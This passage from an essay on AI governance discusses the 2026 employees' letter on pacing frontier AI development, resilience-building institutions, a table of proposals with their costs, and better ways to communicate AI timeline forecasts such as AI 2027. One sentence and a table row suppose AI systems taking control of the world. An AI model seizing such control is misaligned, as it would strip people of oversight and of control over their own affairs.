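In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately.

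This makes the letter's request more robust than a request for a pause. If a slowdown never becomes necessary, governments lose only what they spent on the tools. If it does, they will need ways to check that companies and rival countries are complying, and they can't develop those quickly. The same tools could provide the verification needed for cooperation in the RAND race game.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that nobody yet knows what pacing would involve. He expects governments to attempt it eventually, and warns that they will adopt a flawed method if none has been worked out by then. That is a good reason to start developing one early. But tools that verify large training runs could also help a government monitor computing in general, so designers should limit what the tools can detect.

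### Resilience

That summer, Sam Altman gave another reason for pacing, saying that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Kapoor and colleagues call this sort of resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even if somebody has a dangerous model.

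Kapoor and colleagues want to reform existing institutions, and give clinical trials as an example. They criticise two common attitudes. Some people pay little attention to institutions because they expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle in society. Others recognise the obstacles but want to keep institutions as they are, even when change would help people.

Resilience reduces several of the harms caused by expecting transformative AI, even if people disagree about when it will arrive. A hospital with good backups suffers less if a company rushes out faulty software, and a country that expects to survive a rival's AI, as in the Rideout strategy, has less reason to attack. Someone who pays attention to institutions is also less likely to close a training course just because a new model does well in tests.

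The main limitation of this approach is that backups and faster drug trials would do little against AI systems that had taken control of the world. Reforming institutions also takes years, and transformative AI might arrive sooner. Kapoor and colleagues accept alignment as one of the defences, and their approach is compatible with pacing.

| Proposal | Belief-caused harms it could reduce | Harms it could add |
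|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | Skipped safeguards and racing between American companies | Abuse of the power to block models, weaker competition, delayed benefits |
| The employees' letter | Racing between companies and between countries | Wider surveillance of computing |
| Resilience | Attacks out of fear, damage from hurried releases, premature closures | Complacency, if people treat it as a substitute for preventing a takeover |

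### Forecasts without a deadline

*AI 2027* shows how easily people can treat a forecast as a deadline. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. Ord explains that by the time Kokotajlo was co-writing the scenario, his timelines had lengthened somewhat, and 2027 had become an illustration of how events might go if AI came early. But many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. Kokotajlo's later median of 2030 isn't directly comparable with the original 2027, because it refers to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

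Ord thinks that when academics name a year for an event, they often mean the median of their forecast, while most people take it as the date after which they can complain that the event hasn't happened. If 2027 passes without a transformation, some people will dismiss everyone who warned about AI. That would be a mistake, because Kokotajlo's 2026 forecast gave a 73% chance that the AI he described would not exist by 2028.

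Forecasters can reduce confusion by defining the event they are forecasting, giving probabilities for several periods, and showing earlier forecasts beside the new one with the reason for each change. They should label scenarios as scenarios in the title or the first sentence, because headlines rarely include caveats from footnotes.

Expressing a forecast in terms of people's plans would help even more. By Kokotajlo's figures, a project that finishes when the current presidential term ends in January 2029 has a 72% chance of finishing before the AI arrives, and one that finishes four years later has a 37% chance. Someone who hears only "2030" might assume that the first project is safe and the second is pointless.
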